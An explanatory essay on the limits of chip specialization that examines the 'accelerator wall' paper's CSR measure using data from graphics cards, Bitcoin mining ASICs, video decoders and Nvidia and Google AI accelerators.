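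The GTX 1080 Ti is a reasonable stand-in for the best chip in the data, since it was the fastest gaming card of 2017. The table compares it with later cards in ordinary games. The frame rates from the RTX 4080 Super down are approximate because they come from linking several TechSpot tests that used different games.

| Card | Node | Transistors | Die area | Frame rate at 4K | Frame rate per transistor |
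|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti (2017) | 16 nm | 12.0 billion | 471 mm² | 1 | 1 |
| RTX 2080 (2018) | 12 nm | 13.6 billion | 545 mm² | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| RTX 3080 (2020) | 8 nm | 28.3 billion | 628 mm² | 1.77 | 0.75 |
| RTX 4080 Super (2024) | 4N | 45.9 billion | 379 mm² | 2.7 | 0.70 |
| RTX 5080 (2025) | 4N | 45.6 billion | 378 mm² | 3.0 | 0.78 |

(The RTX 3080's last figure is slightly unfair, because Nvidia sells that card with about a fifth of its cores switched off.)

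The RTX 4080 Super uses 320 watts and has less than half the area that the projection allowed, but it reaches the upper limit of 2.5 times the GTX 1080 Ti's speed, though the exact multiple is uncertain. Results from the review site Gamers Nexus for one game, combined with Notebookcheck's figure for the RTX 2080 Ti, suggest about 2.4, while TechSpot's newer games suggest 3.2. In TechSpot's direct comparison at 1080p, a cheaper 4N card, the RTX 4070 Ti, was 2.4 times as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti. The lower limit of 1.4 was clearly too low. A chip of 815 square millimetres would almost certainly have exceeded the upper limit too, since the RTX 4090 is about 3.5 times as fast as the GTX 1080 Ti by the Gamers Nexus figures, although it needs 450 watts.

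This result reflects the model's underestimate of the transistors more than better chip design. For a 320-watt chip, the paper's power curve for 10 nm to 5 nm puts the number of active transistors (in billions) times the clock speed (in GHz) at about 22. The RTX 4080 Super has 45.9 billion transistors and a clock speed of 2.55 GHz, for a product of 117, more than five times the estimate. The GTX 1080 Ti also exceeded the curve for its own node, but only by a factor of 1.8. Few large chips below 12 nm existed in 2018, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff had little data on how much 5 nm transistors could do with a given amount of power.

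The actual product of transistor count and clock speed rose about sixfold from the GTX 1080 Ti to the RTX 4080 Super, while frame rates rose 2.4 to 3.2 times, which gives a crude CSR of 0.4 to 0.5. The paper's curves give only about a twofold rise in potential, and a CSR of 1.2 to 1.5. The crude figure is probably too low, because it assumes that every extra transistor could work at full speed. But the curve underestimates the newer card by a factor of five, so a CSR well above 1 isn't credible either.

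There are good reasons for a CSR below 1. The newer chip has 64 megabytes of cache, compared with 2.75 on the GTX 1080 Ti. At six transistors per bit, that cache uses about 3.2 billion transistors, and the ray-tracing and matrix units use still more. Memory is only 1.5 times as fast as on the older chip, so without the extra cache the cores would often have to wait for data.

Energy efficiency also passed its projected limit. The RTX 5070 has the same 250-watt rating as the GTX 1080 Ti and is almost three times as fast, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ten years later the iconic GTX 1080 Ti still holds up* (2026). The small RTX 5050, rated at 130 watts, beats the old card at 1080p, which means it produces at least 1.9 times as many frames per joule. The GTX 1080 Ti is an imperfect baseline for testing the projection, because the most efficient chip in the 2019 data was probably smaller and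 drew less power. That chip would need to have been about 1.75 times as efficient as the GTX 1080 Ti for the RTX 5070 to stay within the limit.

Better transistors can explain most of this gain. Going from 16 nm to 5 nm takes three steps (10, 7 and 5 nm). If each step brought only the 1.3-fold improvement that TSMC promises for its A14 process, the three together would bring a 2.2-fold improvement. Older steps usually brought more, so design would account for at most a factor of 1.4 in eight years.

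### Do upscaled pixels and generated frames count?

All the comparisons of ordinary games above count only frames that the chip renders in full. Nvidia's advertising often counts differently, because its cards can also use neural networks to produce part of the picture, with a group of techniques Nvidia calls DLSS.

Upscaling means rendering a frame at a lower resolution and enlarging it. In DLSS's "Quality" mode, a 4K frame starts at 1440p, so the chip renders 3.7 million pixels instead of 8.3 million. A neural network fills in the rest, using detail from earlier frames. In Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 Review*, the card ran six ray-traced games at 40 frames per second or more in 4K, and upscaling raised their average to 100.

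Frame generation adds whole frames between the rendered ones. The latest version inserts up to three for each rendered frame, and Nvidia claims that DLSS as a whole improves performance by up to 8 times, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Review*. Generated frames would account for a factor of 4 and upscaling for the remaining factor of 2.

Counting these pixels makes some sense, because players want a smooth, convincing picture and rasterization itself relies on many approximations. The tensor cores are specialized circuits that produce pixels more efficiently than shaders could, which is the kind of gain specialization is supposed to bring. CSR is also meant to include better algorithms, so a method that skips more than half of the rendering belongs in it.

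TechSpot argues that generated frames are not a real performance gain. Suppose a card renders 60 frames per second and generates three more for each. The screen shows 240, but the game still reacts to the player only 60 times per second. The card also has to finish the next real frame before it can calculate those in between, which adds delay. The generated frames can also contain visible errors. TechSpot calls Nvidia's claim that the RTX 5070 is faster than the RTX 4090 "fundamentally untrue", and warns that counting such frames would reward whichever company inserts the most. *The great Bench GPU retest begins* (2026) explains that Tom's Hardware leaves upscaling and frame generation out of its standard tests.

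The objection about delay applies to frame generation but not to upscaling, because an upscaled game renders more frames per second and responds sooner. Upscaling is closer to video encoding, where a faster result counts as an improvement only if the picture is equally good. Generated frames make motion look smoother, and measuring that separately would be more accurate.

The choice has a large effect on CSR. If upscaling doubles the frame rate and its pixels count in full, the RTX 4080 Super's rough CSR rises from 0.4–0.5 to about 1. With Nvidia's full factor of 8, it would be between 3 and 4, and the plateau would seem to have ended.

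But cards without tensor cores can use upscaling too. TechSpot tested the GTX 1080 Ti with AMD's FSR, which runs on ordinary shader cores. The frame rate rose from about 60 to about 80 in *Horizon Forbidden West*, and from 50 to between 70 and 80 in *Star Wars Jedi: Survivor*. If upscaling is counted for both cards, much of the newer card's extra advantage disappears, although FSR's picture quality varies more from game to game. Nvidia also released most of its 2025 DLSS improvements to older RTX cards through a software update, so players didn't need a new chip to get them.

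## Why do the returns from specialization shrink, and can the measured plateau be trusted?

Returns from specialization shrink because a dedicated chip saves energy mainly by leaving out work the task doesn't need, and designers can leave out the same work only once. The finding that later returns fall almost to zero is less certain, because it depends on chip specialization return (CSR), which is calculated from an estimate of how much of the gain came from better transistors. With a second estimate for mining chips, the gain from design is large before 2016 and small since.

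### Overhead can be removed only once

Suppose a processor spends e joules on the useful part of an operation and o joules on overhead, such as fetching instructions and moving data around. Removing all the overhead would improve energy efficiency by

maximum gain = (e + o) ÷ e

With e = 1 and o = 99, the limit is a 100-fold gain. In practice, designers remove overhead in stages. The table shows what happens if each new chip removes 90% of the overhead left in the previous one.

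| Chip | Useful energy | Overhead | Gain over the previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose processor | 1 | 99 | |
| First dedicated chip | 1 | 9.9 | 9.2 times |
| Second | 1 | 0.99 | 5.5 times |
| Third | 1 | 0.099 | 1.8 times |
| Fourth | 1 | 0.0099 | 1.09 times |

The fourth team of designers does its job as thoroughly as the first and gets 9% for it.

Real processors have even more overhead than this example. In *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*, Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) attribute to overhead over 90% of the energy used by a simple processor and over 99.9% of the energy used by a modern one that reorders its instructions. On one 28 nm processor, an instruction to add two numbers took more than 250 picojoules, while the addition itself needs 0.063 picojoules. By the formula, a circuit that only added could be about 4,000 times as efficient.

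Darwin, a chip that Dally and Turakhia helped design, compares DNA sequences. One step of the comparison took 81 nanojoules on a 14 nm Intel processor and 3.1 picojoules on Darwin, which is 26,000 times less, even though Darwin is a 40 nm design. Only 0.3 of the 3.1 picojoules go to arithmetic. The other 2.8 go to storing a four-bit record of how the chip reached its result. A method that didn't need this record could make Darwin up to ten times as efficient, but if every method needs it, almost no overhead is left to remove. How much of the energy counts as e or o therefore depends on the algorithm, and engineers can't always tell in advance how much overhead remains.

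Once the overhead is gone, efficiency improves only if e falls. Better transistors still reduce it, but only modestly. According to Dally and colleagues, when a recent node shrinks a circuit's dimensions by 30%, the energy of its logic falls by only 10% to 20%, and the energy of moving data hardly changes. Designers can also reduce e by lowering the voltage or using narrower arithmetic.

A better algorithm can bring much larger gains, as it did for Darwin, a chip that aligns DNA sequences. Alignment is slow on a CPU, so existing software first filters out unlikely matches and then carefully aligns the rest. Darwin aligns sequences 150,000 times as fast as a CPU, but filtering is limited by memory speed, so running the old method on the chip would have made the whole program only 4 or 5 times as fast. Its designers instead cut the time for filtering 200-fold and sent 560 times as many candidates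 to alignment, which made the whole program more than 200 times as fast. Bitcoin miners can't change their algorithm this way because the network's hash function is fixed.

### Simplification, partitioning and heterogeneity

Fuchs and Wentzlaff sort specialization techniques into three concepts. Simplification means shrinking or omitting parts, partitioning means dividing the work among copies of a circuit that run at the same time, and heterogeneity means using differently designed circuits for different parts of the task. Designers can apply each concept to a chip's memory, its internal connections or its arithmetic. In Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, the multipliers are only 8-bit (simplification), many of them run at the same time (partitioning), and a separate circuit computes one common function (heterogeneity).

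To show that every concept has a limit, the paper represents a task as a dataflow graph, a diagram with a point for each input, operation and result, and arrows from each point to those that use its value. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven additions. Four can happen at once, then two, then one.

| Concept | Extreme case | What limits it | Adding eight numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplification | One small circuit does every operation in turn | Time grows with the number of arrows | One adder takes seven steps |
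| Partitioning | Every operation that can run now has its own circuit | Time can't fall below the longest chain of dependent operations | Four adders take three steps, and a fifth would sit idle |
| Heterogeneity | A table stores the answer to every possible input | The table doubles in size with each extra bit of input | For 8-bit numbers, the table needs 2^64 entries |

This is good evidence that the room for improvement is finite, but it doesn't show how close a real chip is to exhausting it. The limits describe how time and space grow with the size of the task and ignore constant factors, so a 20% saving such as AsicBoost's would not show up. They also assume unlimited silicon, and a different algorithm would have a different graph. The graph also leaves out energy, which is what limits miners.

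Better evidence that most of the gain comes early is how close a flexible design can get to a dedicated one. Nowatzki, Gangadhar and colleagues (2016), in *Pushing the Limits of Accelerator Efficiency While Retaining Programmability*, examined four dedicated accelerators, for neural networks, image filters and databases, and found that they all used the same few techniques:

- many units working in parallel
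- arithmetic circuits made for the problem
- direct links between units
- special storage for data that the chip uses repeatedly
- simple control circuits

They then combined these techniques in a programmable design with many tiny processor cores. In their tests, it was as fast as each dedicated accelerator and needed at most four times the area and power. They estimated that large general-purpose cores were 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. The customized video encoder of 2010 had used much the same approach to come within a factor of three of an ASIC. Once designers have applied the common techniques, switching to a fully dedicated circuit gains another factor of about 2 to 4.

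### Sixteen simulated accelerators

Chips on sale rarely come with an account of which technique contributed what, so Fuchs and Wentzlaff also ran simulations. They took 16 kernels, the short and demanding core routines of programs, including encryption, sorting, matrix multiplication, graph search and molecular dynamics. For each they used Aladdin, a tool that estimates the speed and power of an accelerator before anyone designs it in detail. They varied three settings:

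- the node, in seven steps from 45 to 5 nm
- the number of parallel parts, from 1 to 524,288
- the degree of simplification, from 1 to 13

Each kernel's best improvement over the baseline, a 45 nm accelerator with no partitioning or simplification, came from four sources: partitioning, heterogeneity, simplification and newer transistors. Partitioning contributed most to performance, and newer transistors contributed most to energy efficiency. Simplification saved energy but did not improve performance.

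The causes mix in one kernel, which filters points in a three-dimensional grid. Adding parallel units made it faster until every operation that could run at the same time had its own unit. Beyond that point, a 45 nm chip gained nothing from more units. Chips on newer nodes still gained a little, because faster circuits let a designer fit several operations into one clock cycle. The paper counts this last gain as heterogeneity, but it wouldn't exist without the faster transistors.

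The paper concludes that CSR was low for these kernels, partly because of how Fuchs and Wentzlaff classify the gains. They count partitioning as dependent on transistors, since more parallel units need more of them. Partitioning was the largest source of speed, so little could remain to credit to design. The baseline was also already an accelerator, so the simulation leaves out the gain from moving from a CPU to an accelerator, and it tries only known techniques on fixed algorithms.

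### The tasks that suit a chip best leave the least to improve

In their SIGARCH post, the two engineers name a typical obstacle for each of the three histories. Bitcoin mining is a confined computation, which means the calculation is fixed and has an obvious layout in hardware. A reasonable first chip already removes most of the overhead, so e can't change much after that. Graphics is massively parallel, so designers can keep adding cores, but doubling the number of identical cores doubles both the work done and the power used, and the energy per operation stays the same. Video decoding is mature, and after three decades of study, designers build decoders from similar blocks.

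The same properties make a task worth a dedicated chip. The post calls this a paradox and adds, "Optimization gains are non-recurring."

Neural networks fit the description less well. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, argues that a more specialized 12 nm chip could outperform Nvidia's 7 nm A100 and 5 nm H100. If that is right, better design in this field could still more than make up for being two manufacturing generations behind. But the chip exists only as a model. GPUs also still carry overhead from their more general uses, such as very large register files, and removing it would be another one-time gain.

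### Who gets the credit for parallel circuits?

CSR counts extra circuits as a gain from manufacturing, but somebody had to find a way to keep all those transistors busy.

Darwin's alignment circuit can run 4,096 units in parallel only because each unit is so specialized. A single unit is 37 times as fast as the CPU, and running all 4,096 multiplies the speed by another 4,034. Each unit occupies only 0.004 square millimetres, so all of them fit in about 16 square millimetres. Each also has its own small memory. Together the units store nearly two terabytes of notes per second, and if they had to share the main memory, most of them would spend their time waiting.

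Fuchs and Wentzlaff accept part of this objection. They concede in their paper that even keeping CSR level is difficult, because a more complex chip needs a new architecture and new ways to program it. The SIGARCH post describes gains from a larger hardware budget as "not as good" as gains on a fixed budget. The rest of their answer has to be inferred, but they would probably say that CSR is meant to show what designers could still achieve if transistors stopped improving, not to measure effort. Designers would then have no extra circuits to fill.

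That answer works for the paper's question, and it also means that a flat CSR is not evidence that designers were idle. A company that copied its old chip onto a new node without finding a way to use the additional transistors would see its CSR fall.

### A second estimate of the transistors' share

The denominator of CSR comes from a model, so an error there can hide a design gain or create a false one. Suppose the model overstates the benefit of each new node by 20%. After four nodes the error would compound to a factor of 2.07, enough to hide a real doubling in design quality.

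In their post, Fuchs and Wentzlaff call specialization "almost impossible to quantify" directly, so they model the transistors instead. They would presumably add that an error common to all chips cancels out, since CSR only compares chips with each other. This is true for two chips on the same node, but the error might not cancel between chips on different nodes, because the model uses different curves for old and new nodes.

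The model also ignores what the chip is for, and this matters when a task depends on memory. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 12 to 3 nm lets a chip of the same size do 14.5 times as much arithmetic. For a typical large language model, it assumes that 64% of the running time depends on arithmetic, 26% on the speed of memory, which the new node doesn't improve, and 10% on delays that shrink by a factor of about 2.6. The total speedup is then

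1 ÷ (0.64 ÷ 14.5 + 0.26 + 0.10 ÷ 2.6) = 2.9

An unchanged design would have a CSR of 2.9 ÷ 14.5, or 0.2, if measured against arithmetic capacity, and its designers would seem to have become five times worse. The 2019 model is less extreme because it includes a power limit, but it doesn't account for time spent waiting on memory.

Mining needs almost no memory, so it is the best case for checking the denominator. In *Moonwalk*, Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues (2017) collected manufacturing data from their own design tools, published sources and interviews with industry experts. The energy column below assumes each node's normal voltage.

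| Node | Cost of a set of masks | Reduction in energy per operation from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm | $290,000 | |
| 90 nm | $560,000 | 2.1 times |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | 1.4 times |
| 40 nm | $1.25 million | 2.0 times |
| 28 nm | $2.25 million | 1.4 times |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | 2.2 times |

The 110 nm Avalon lies between the first two rows, so moving its design to 16 nm should have made it 9 to 18 times as efficient. For the later period, *Defying Moore* estimates that the power needed falls by a factor of 3.0 between 16 and 5 nm. Dividing these figures into the gains of actual mining hardware gives a second set of design gains. (The S21 Pro's 5 nm node comes from dealers, and the best chip of 2016 is the one implied by the 2019 projections, at about 60 J/TH.)

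| Comparison | Gain in hashes per joule | Share of the transistors | Left for design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon (2013) to Antminer S9 (2016) | 68 to 93 times | 9 to 18 times | 4 to 11 times |
| Best chip of 2016 to S21 Pro (2024) | 4.0 to 4.4 times | 3.0 times | 1.3 to 1.5 times |
| Antminer S9 (2016) to S21 Pro (2024) | 6.5 times | 3.0 times | 2.2 times |

The first row contradicts the 2019 paper, which found that CSR for energy declined among mining ASICs. Much of the gain in that row probably comes from low voltage, but that should count as a design gain in CSR, so the reported decline looks doubtful.

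The later rows fit the plateau better. Design contributed about 4% to 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, depending on the starting point, down from at least 45% a year before 2016. On this evidence, the slowdown in design gains is real, but a completely flat CSR is probably an artefact of the model.

### The first chip and the changing task

Because CSR is relative, a poor first chip makes all its successors look well designed. The makers of the first mining ASICs wanted a "working, not necessarily optimal" design (Taylor, 2017), which inflates later gains and makes a plateau harder to see. Yet Fuchs and Wentzlaff found that designers only doubled the hashes per second per square millimetre beyond what the transistors provided. With a better first chip, the gain would have been even smaller.

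An unusually good first chip would have the opposite effect. So would ending the comparison with the first design on a new node, since such designs tend to score worse than their predecessors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff don't discuss the choice of baseline at length. They would probably reply that they looked at trends over many chips, not at single pairs. That defence is fair for graphics, where each game has data for more than 20 cards, but weaker for video, where one low-voltage decoder from outside the sample of 12 beat all 12 on energy.

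The baseline also determines whether the measured gain includes the one-time jump to a new platform. Including the move from CPUs would multiply mining's gain in CSR by roughly a thousand, but miners can't expect another such jump because there is no obvious platform after the ASIC.

Another problem is that CSR assumes the task stays the same. In *Accelerator Wall*, a set of slides for a university computer architecture course, Sinclair presents the paper's results and then objects that "Applications and software are not static". For example, newer video standards require more work per pixel, so a decoder that handles them well can seem to have gained nothing.

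Fuchs and Wentzlaff say that stable, well-studied tasks are easier to predict, and that new algorithms could still raise CSR for neural networks. Presumably, they would start a new series whenever the task changes. This would make the measure more accurate but narrow the claim. Many fields change their algorithms every few years, so a plateau in those fields might never last long. The accelerator wall would then matter mainly for tasks that nobody is free to change, like Bitcoin's hash function.

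### Did miners buy newer nodes because they paid sooner?

Design gains may have been low because mining companies could make money faster by moving to new nodes, rather than because designers had run out of ideas. Fuchs and Wentzlaff partly support this explanation, since they attribute the rush to new nodes to the cost of electricity.

Taylor's figures make it possible to put a price on time. While mining difficulty grew by 13.7% every two weeks, a machine that arrived three months late earned only 43% of the bitcoins it would have earned on schedule. A redesign that took three extra months therefore had to make the machine 2.3 times as fast for the same price, just to break even. By the same calculation, a gain of 1.25 times, which is what AsicBoost offers, justified a delay of about 24 days. (This leaves out electricity, which would favour the more efficient machine somewhat.)

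New nodes offered more than that. Moving from 28 to 16 nm cut the energy per operation by a factor of 2.2 and, according to Khazraee and colleagues, the cost of silicon for the same speed by 1.5. A redesigned chip needs new masks even if it stays on its old node, so the extra cost of masks for 16 nm was about $3.5 million. That is the price of some 1,600 Antminer S9s, which sold for $2,100 each. For a manufacturer with large orders, the newer node was clearly the better purchase. (The move from 40 to 28 nm was less attractive, because silicon for the same speed became about 10% more expensive. Only the savings on electricity justified it.)

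Makers of less popular chips, by contrast, have more reason to improve their designs on an old node than to move to a new one. Dally and colleagues calculated that an accelerator for assembling genomes would be cheapest at 40 nm for a total of 100,000 genomes, and that 16 nm would pay off only at a million.

Mining chips also started on old manufacturing nodes. They moved from 130 nm in January 2013 to 16 nm, the most advanced node of the time, by mid-2015. No industry can repeat such a jump once it has caught up. With so much improvement available from newer nodes, CSR by area would have stayed low in those years whether or not good design ideas remained.

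The years after 2016 are a better test, because miners then had to wait for each new node. If designers had only been postponing their best ideas, large gains should have followed. The second estimate gives a factor of 1.3 to 2.2 over eight years, which is useful but far below the 4 to 11 of the early period. The economic explanation therefore fits the years up to 2016 well and the later years much less well. It may apply more to graphics chips, where Nvidia doubled the frames per joule of its small cards while staying at 28 nm.

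The choice between a new node and a new design could also change as manufacturing becomes more expensive. Yu and Wentzlaff (2026), in *Area Bloating and the Future of Specialization*, modelled accelerators over the next eight nodes. If designers continue as they do now and want performance to keep rising as it has, chips at the node labelled A1.8 would need at least 78 times the area of chips at 3 nm and cost at least 117 times as much to make. In this later work, they treat area and cost as a major limit, and they expect liquid cooling to keep even chips with a few stacked layers running without dark silicon. One remedy they propose is less specialization, using circuits that a chip can reconfigure for several tasks instead of a separate block of silicon for each.

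## Which of these histories do AI chips resemble?

AI chips resemble graphics chips most closely, because developers keep changing the programs that run on them. But the circuits that multiply matrices, which perform most of the computation, are becoming more like mining chips. They have little overhead left to remove, and designers have already achieved most of the gain from using numbers with fewer bits.

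A neural network contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, which its developers set by training it on examples. To run the trained network, which is called inference, the chip multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, passes the result to the next layer, and repeats this until it reaches an answer.

### The evidence of 2019

Google built its first TPU because speech recognition alone would have forced it to double its CPU-based data centres, according to Fuchs and Wentzlaff. The chip's 80-fold gain in energy efficiency over CPUs came from a change of platform, like the move from CPUs to ASICs in Bitcoin mining. Much of the chip is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass data to their neighbours, so a number read once from memory is used in many multiplications.

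To see what happens after such a jump, Fuchs and Wentzlaff compared 11 published FPGA designs for AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognizes objects in photographs, and nine for VGG-16, a more accurate one from 2014. All ran on 28 nm or 20 nm FPGAs. The newer process mattered a lot, because most of the 20 nm designs were faster and more energy-efficient than the 28 nm ones.

| Best improvement over the weakest design | AlexNet | VGG-16 |
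|---|---|---|
| Throughput | about 24 times | about 9 times |
| Energy efficiency | about 14 times | about 7 times |
| CSR | up to 6 times | up to 6 times |

A sixfold rise in CSR within a few years is far more than the same paper found for mining ASICs, video decoders or graphics chips. Some of the rise came from mathematics, such as one team's use of the Winograd transform, which replaces some of the multiplications in a small image filter with additions. The transform's simplest two-dimensional form computes four outputs of a 3 × 3 filter with 16 multiplications instead of 36.

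However, the fastest designs had no better CSR than slightly slower ones, and were faster because they used more of the FPGA's circuits. VGG-16 improved less than AlexNet because it has three times as much data and needs about 20 times as many operations per image, which made it harder to fit on the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected CSR to level off for neural networks too as the field matured.

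Researchers soon moved on from both networks, so the forecast was never properly tested on either. In a lecture in Singapore, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) said that GoogLeNet, another network of that period, was more accurate than VGG-16 with about a tenth of the operations. That roughly tenfold reduction is larger than the throughput gain from the weakest VGG-16 design to the best.

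### Where Nvidia's gains came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, has broken down the company's gains in AI performance by source at least twice. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) covered the gains from the K20X, a 2012 chip, to the H100. His 2026 lecture extended the comparison to Blackwell, the generation after the H100.

| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to Blackwell |
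|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 times | 32 times |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 times | about 13 times |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| Skipping zeros (sparsity) | 2 times | 2 times |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | none | 2 times |
| Total | 1,000 times | 5,000 times |

(Dally doesn't state the 13 in the last column. It is the factor needed to reach 5,000.)

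Manufacturing contributed a factor of only 3, whereas it explained most of the gain in mining ASICs. However, the totals compare peak speeds, and the slower chip works with 32-bit numbers while Blackwell works with 4-bit ones. The table also has no row for power. From the A100 to the H100, peak speed rose 3.2 times, but power rose from 400 to 700 watts, so peak operations per joule rose only 1.8 times. (The A100's power comes from an earlier version of the slides, hosted by ACM. Dally's 2023 slides credit the H100 with a higher efficiency than its stated speed and power imply.)

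Design gains were largest between 2016 and 2018. Nvidia's P100, V100 and Quadro 8000 all belong to the 16 nm generation in Dally's classification, but their peak speed rose from 21 to 125 and then 261 trillion operations per second. Nvidia achieved this 12-fold increase by adding matrix units and switching to 8-bit integers, although the chips also differed in size.

From the H100 to Blackwell, the total rose fivefold. Halving the length of the numbers accounts for a factor of 2, doubling the silicon for another 2, and manufacturing for 1.2. These multiply to 4.8, which leaves almost nothing for other design improvements. Dally's factors are rounded, so design could still have contributed a modest gain, but nothing close to the gains of 2016 to 2018.

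### Which sources of gain have a floor?

Each GPU instruction uses about 30 picojoules on overhead before any arithmetic starts. Nvidia reduced overhead's share of the energy by making each instruction do more arithmetic. The table uses Dally's energy figures, adjusted to a 45 nm process. The last column shows how much more efficient each operation would be without any overhead.

| Instruction | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead as a share of the total | Largest possible further gain |
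|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 1.5 pJ | 95% | 21 times |
| Four multiplications and additions | 6 pJ | 83% | 6 times |
| Matrix instruction, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 21% | 1.27 times |
| Matrix instruction, 8-bit | 160 pJ | 16% | 1.19 times |
| GPUs on sale in 2026 | Not stated | 11% | 1.12 times |

By these figures, removing every instruction from a current GPU would make its matrix multiplication only about 12% more efficient. Dally has an interest in this argument, since Nvidia sells programmable chips and competes with makers of dedicated ones. But a comparison of chips on sale supports it. In 2020, Dally and colleagues found that a dedicated AI chip recognized about 150 images per joule and an Nvidia GPU 71. They attributed the gap to the chips' different types of external memory, since the two chips were about equally efficient at arithmetic. The GPU had no dedicated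 circuits for comparing DNA sequences, and an ASIC was about 64 times as efficient at that task.

The gains from shortening numbers are also limited. A multiplication combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the energy it uses to about a quarter. Nvidia has gone from 32-bit numbers to 16, 8 and 4 bits, and two more halvings would leave a single bit.

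Four bits can represent only 16 different values, so accuracy depends on which values the designer chooses. Suppose the weights in a layer range from −0.8 to 0.8 but most lie near zero. Sixteen evenly spaced values across the whole range would be about 0.11 apart. If the designer covers only −0.2 to 0.2 and rounds anything outside that range to the nearest end point, the values are only about 0.027 apart. The few large weights become less accurate, but most of the others become more accurate. Dally estimates that choosing this range well makes four bits almost as accurate as six. Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, also gives each group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits on average.

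Dally expects future chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits", and he points out that clever coding can bring the average below one bit. But the network still has to keep enough information to give good answers, and reducing the energy for multiplication matters less once that energy is already low. In a research chip from Nvidia, arithmetic used 47% of the energy, so eliminating that energy entirely would have less than doubled the chip's efficiency. Shorter numbers also reduce the energy for moving data, but only in proportion to their length.

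The gain from sparsity depends on how many weights a network can do without. Nvidia's chips require at least two zeros in every group of four weights and skip them, which doubles the peak speed. Dally and colleagues report that some networks work with only 10% to 30% of their weights, so a larger gain may be possible. But the useful weights are scattered irregularly, and Dally spent four or five years looking for an efficient way to exploit such patterns before Nvidia settled on the fixed two-in-four rule.

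Adding silicon has no such floor, but it costs money and uses power. Low voltage could save energy in AI chips as it did in miners. Nvidia's research chip reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt at 0.46 V, the bottom of its voltage range. Its clock ran at 152 MHz at that voltage, compared with 1,760 MHz at top speed, so running at the most efficient setting takes nearly 12 times as much silicon to do the same work in the same time.

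### Later chips from Google and Nvidia

Stanford slides from 2026 list the peak speed of each generation of Google's TPUs in the same 16-bit format, so comparing the generations leaves out the effect of shorter numbers.

| | TPU v2 | TPU v4 | TPU v7 | Rise from v2 to v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, trillion operations per second | 46 | 275 | 2,300 | 50 times |
| Memory speed, gigabytes per second | 600 | 1,228 | 7,370 | 12 times |
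| Operations for each byte the memory can deliver | 77 | 224 | 312 | 4 times |

A fiftyfold gain at constant precision is large, but we can infer little about CSR from it because the slides don't give the chips' power or area. TPU v7 also combines several pieces of silicon in one package.

Rubin, Nvidia's next generation after Blackwell, keeps the 4-bit format. Nvidia rates it at 35 petaflops for training and 50 for inference (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), or 3.5 and 5 times Blackwell's speeds. So peak speed can still rise substantially without shorter numbers, though these ratings don't show how much of the increase comes from a newer process, more silicon or higher power. Nvidia also claims up to 10 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt on one kind of large model, but this is a seller's best case for a complete system and includes the effects of changes to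 memory, networking and software.

Benchmark results are more useful than peak ratings. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark that requires a minimum accuracy, Blackwell systems trained a large language model up to 3.2 times as fast as the same number of GPUs from the H100's generation, Hopper (Nvidia). But each Blackwell GPU contains two large pieces of silicon to Hopper's one, so the gain per piece was at most 1.6 times, even though Blackwell used 4-bit numbers where Hopper used 8-bit ones.

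Designers can also adapt chips to changes in the models. Many recent models write long chains of reasoning, which puts more load on attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to earlier ones. Nvidia doubled the speed of attention in Blackwell Ultra, an improved version of Blackwell, and made 4-bit arithmetic 50% faster. It reports up to 45% higher throughput on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model.

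Software adds to these gains without a new chip. Dally says six months of tuning made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast in MLPerf. This would count as a design gain under CSR, although part of it only reflects how poorly the first software used the chip.

### Moving weights costs more than multiplying them

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce a token for a single user, the chip has to read every weight the model uses and do two operations with it, a multiplication and an addition. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. TPU v7 can do 312 operations in the time its memory takes to deliver a byte, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

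Operators avoid most of this waste by serving many users together. If 300 users each need a token, the chip reads the weights once and uses them 300 times. But serving more users at once slows each user's answer, and the chip must still read a separate record of each user's conversation. Processing a user's question is much easier because the chip can handle all the question's tokens at once.

Reading memory also takes most of the energy. Dally's 2023 slides include figures for a 45 nm process, in which reading 32 bits takes 640 picojoules from a separate memory chip but only 5 from a small memory on the chip itself. At that rate, reading an 8-bit weight from the separate chip takes 160 picojoules, roughly 700 times the 0.23 or so needed to multiply and add 8-bit numbers. The ratios differ on newer processes, but moving data still takes more energy than arithmetic when each weight is used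 only once or a few times.

So a whole AI system has much more room for improvement than the 11% overhead in matrix instructions suggests. Bitcoin mining has no such gap, because a hashing circuit needs almost no outside data.

### Five features compared

| Feature | Bitcoin mining | Video decoding | Games | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the algorithm fixed? | Yes | Within each video standard | Partly: drawing triangles is stable, lighting programs change | Partly: matrix multiplication is stable, networks change often |
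| Must answers be exact? | Yes, though a few failed attempts do little harm | Yes, in every pixel | No | No, if the model still answers well |
| How much data moves per operation? | Almost none | A lot, mostly pixels from earlier frames | A lot, mainly surface pictures and pixels | Little when reading a question, a great deal when answering a single user |
| How much overhead remains? | Very little | Little in the decoder, more in outside memory | Some, because shaders are programmable | About 11% in matrix instructions, much more in moving data |
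| Who can change the task? | No miner alone, only the network as a whole | Standards bodies | Game developers | AI developers, some of whom also design chips |

The biggest difference between AI and mining is that AI can tolerate inexact arithmetic. Nvidia's largest gain, a factor of 32, came from using shorter numbers, which miners can't do because SHA-256 requires 32-bit words. AI developers have more in common with video encoder designers, who can reduce computation as long as the result is good enough.

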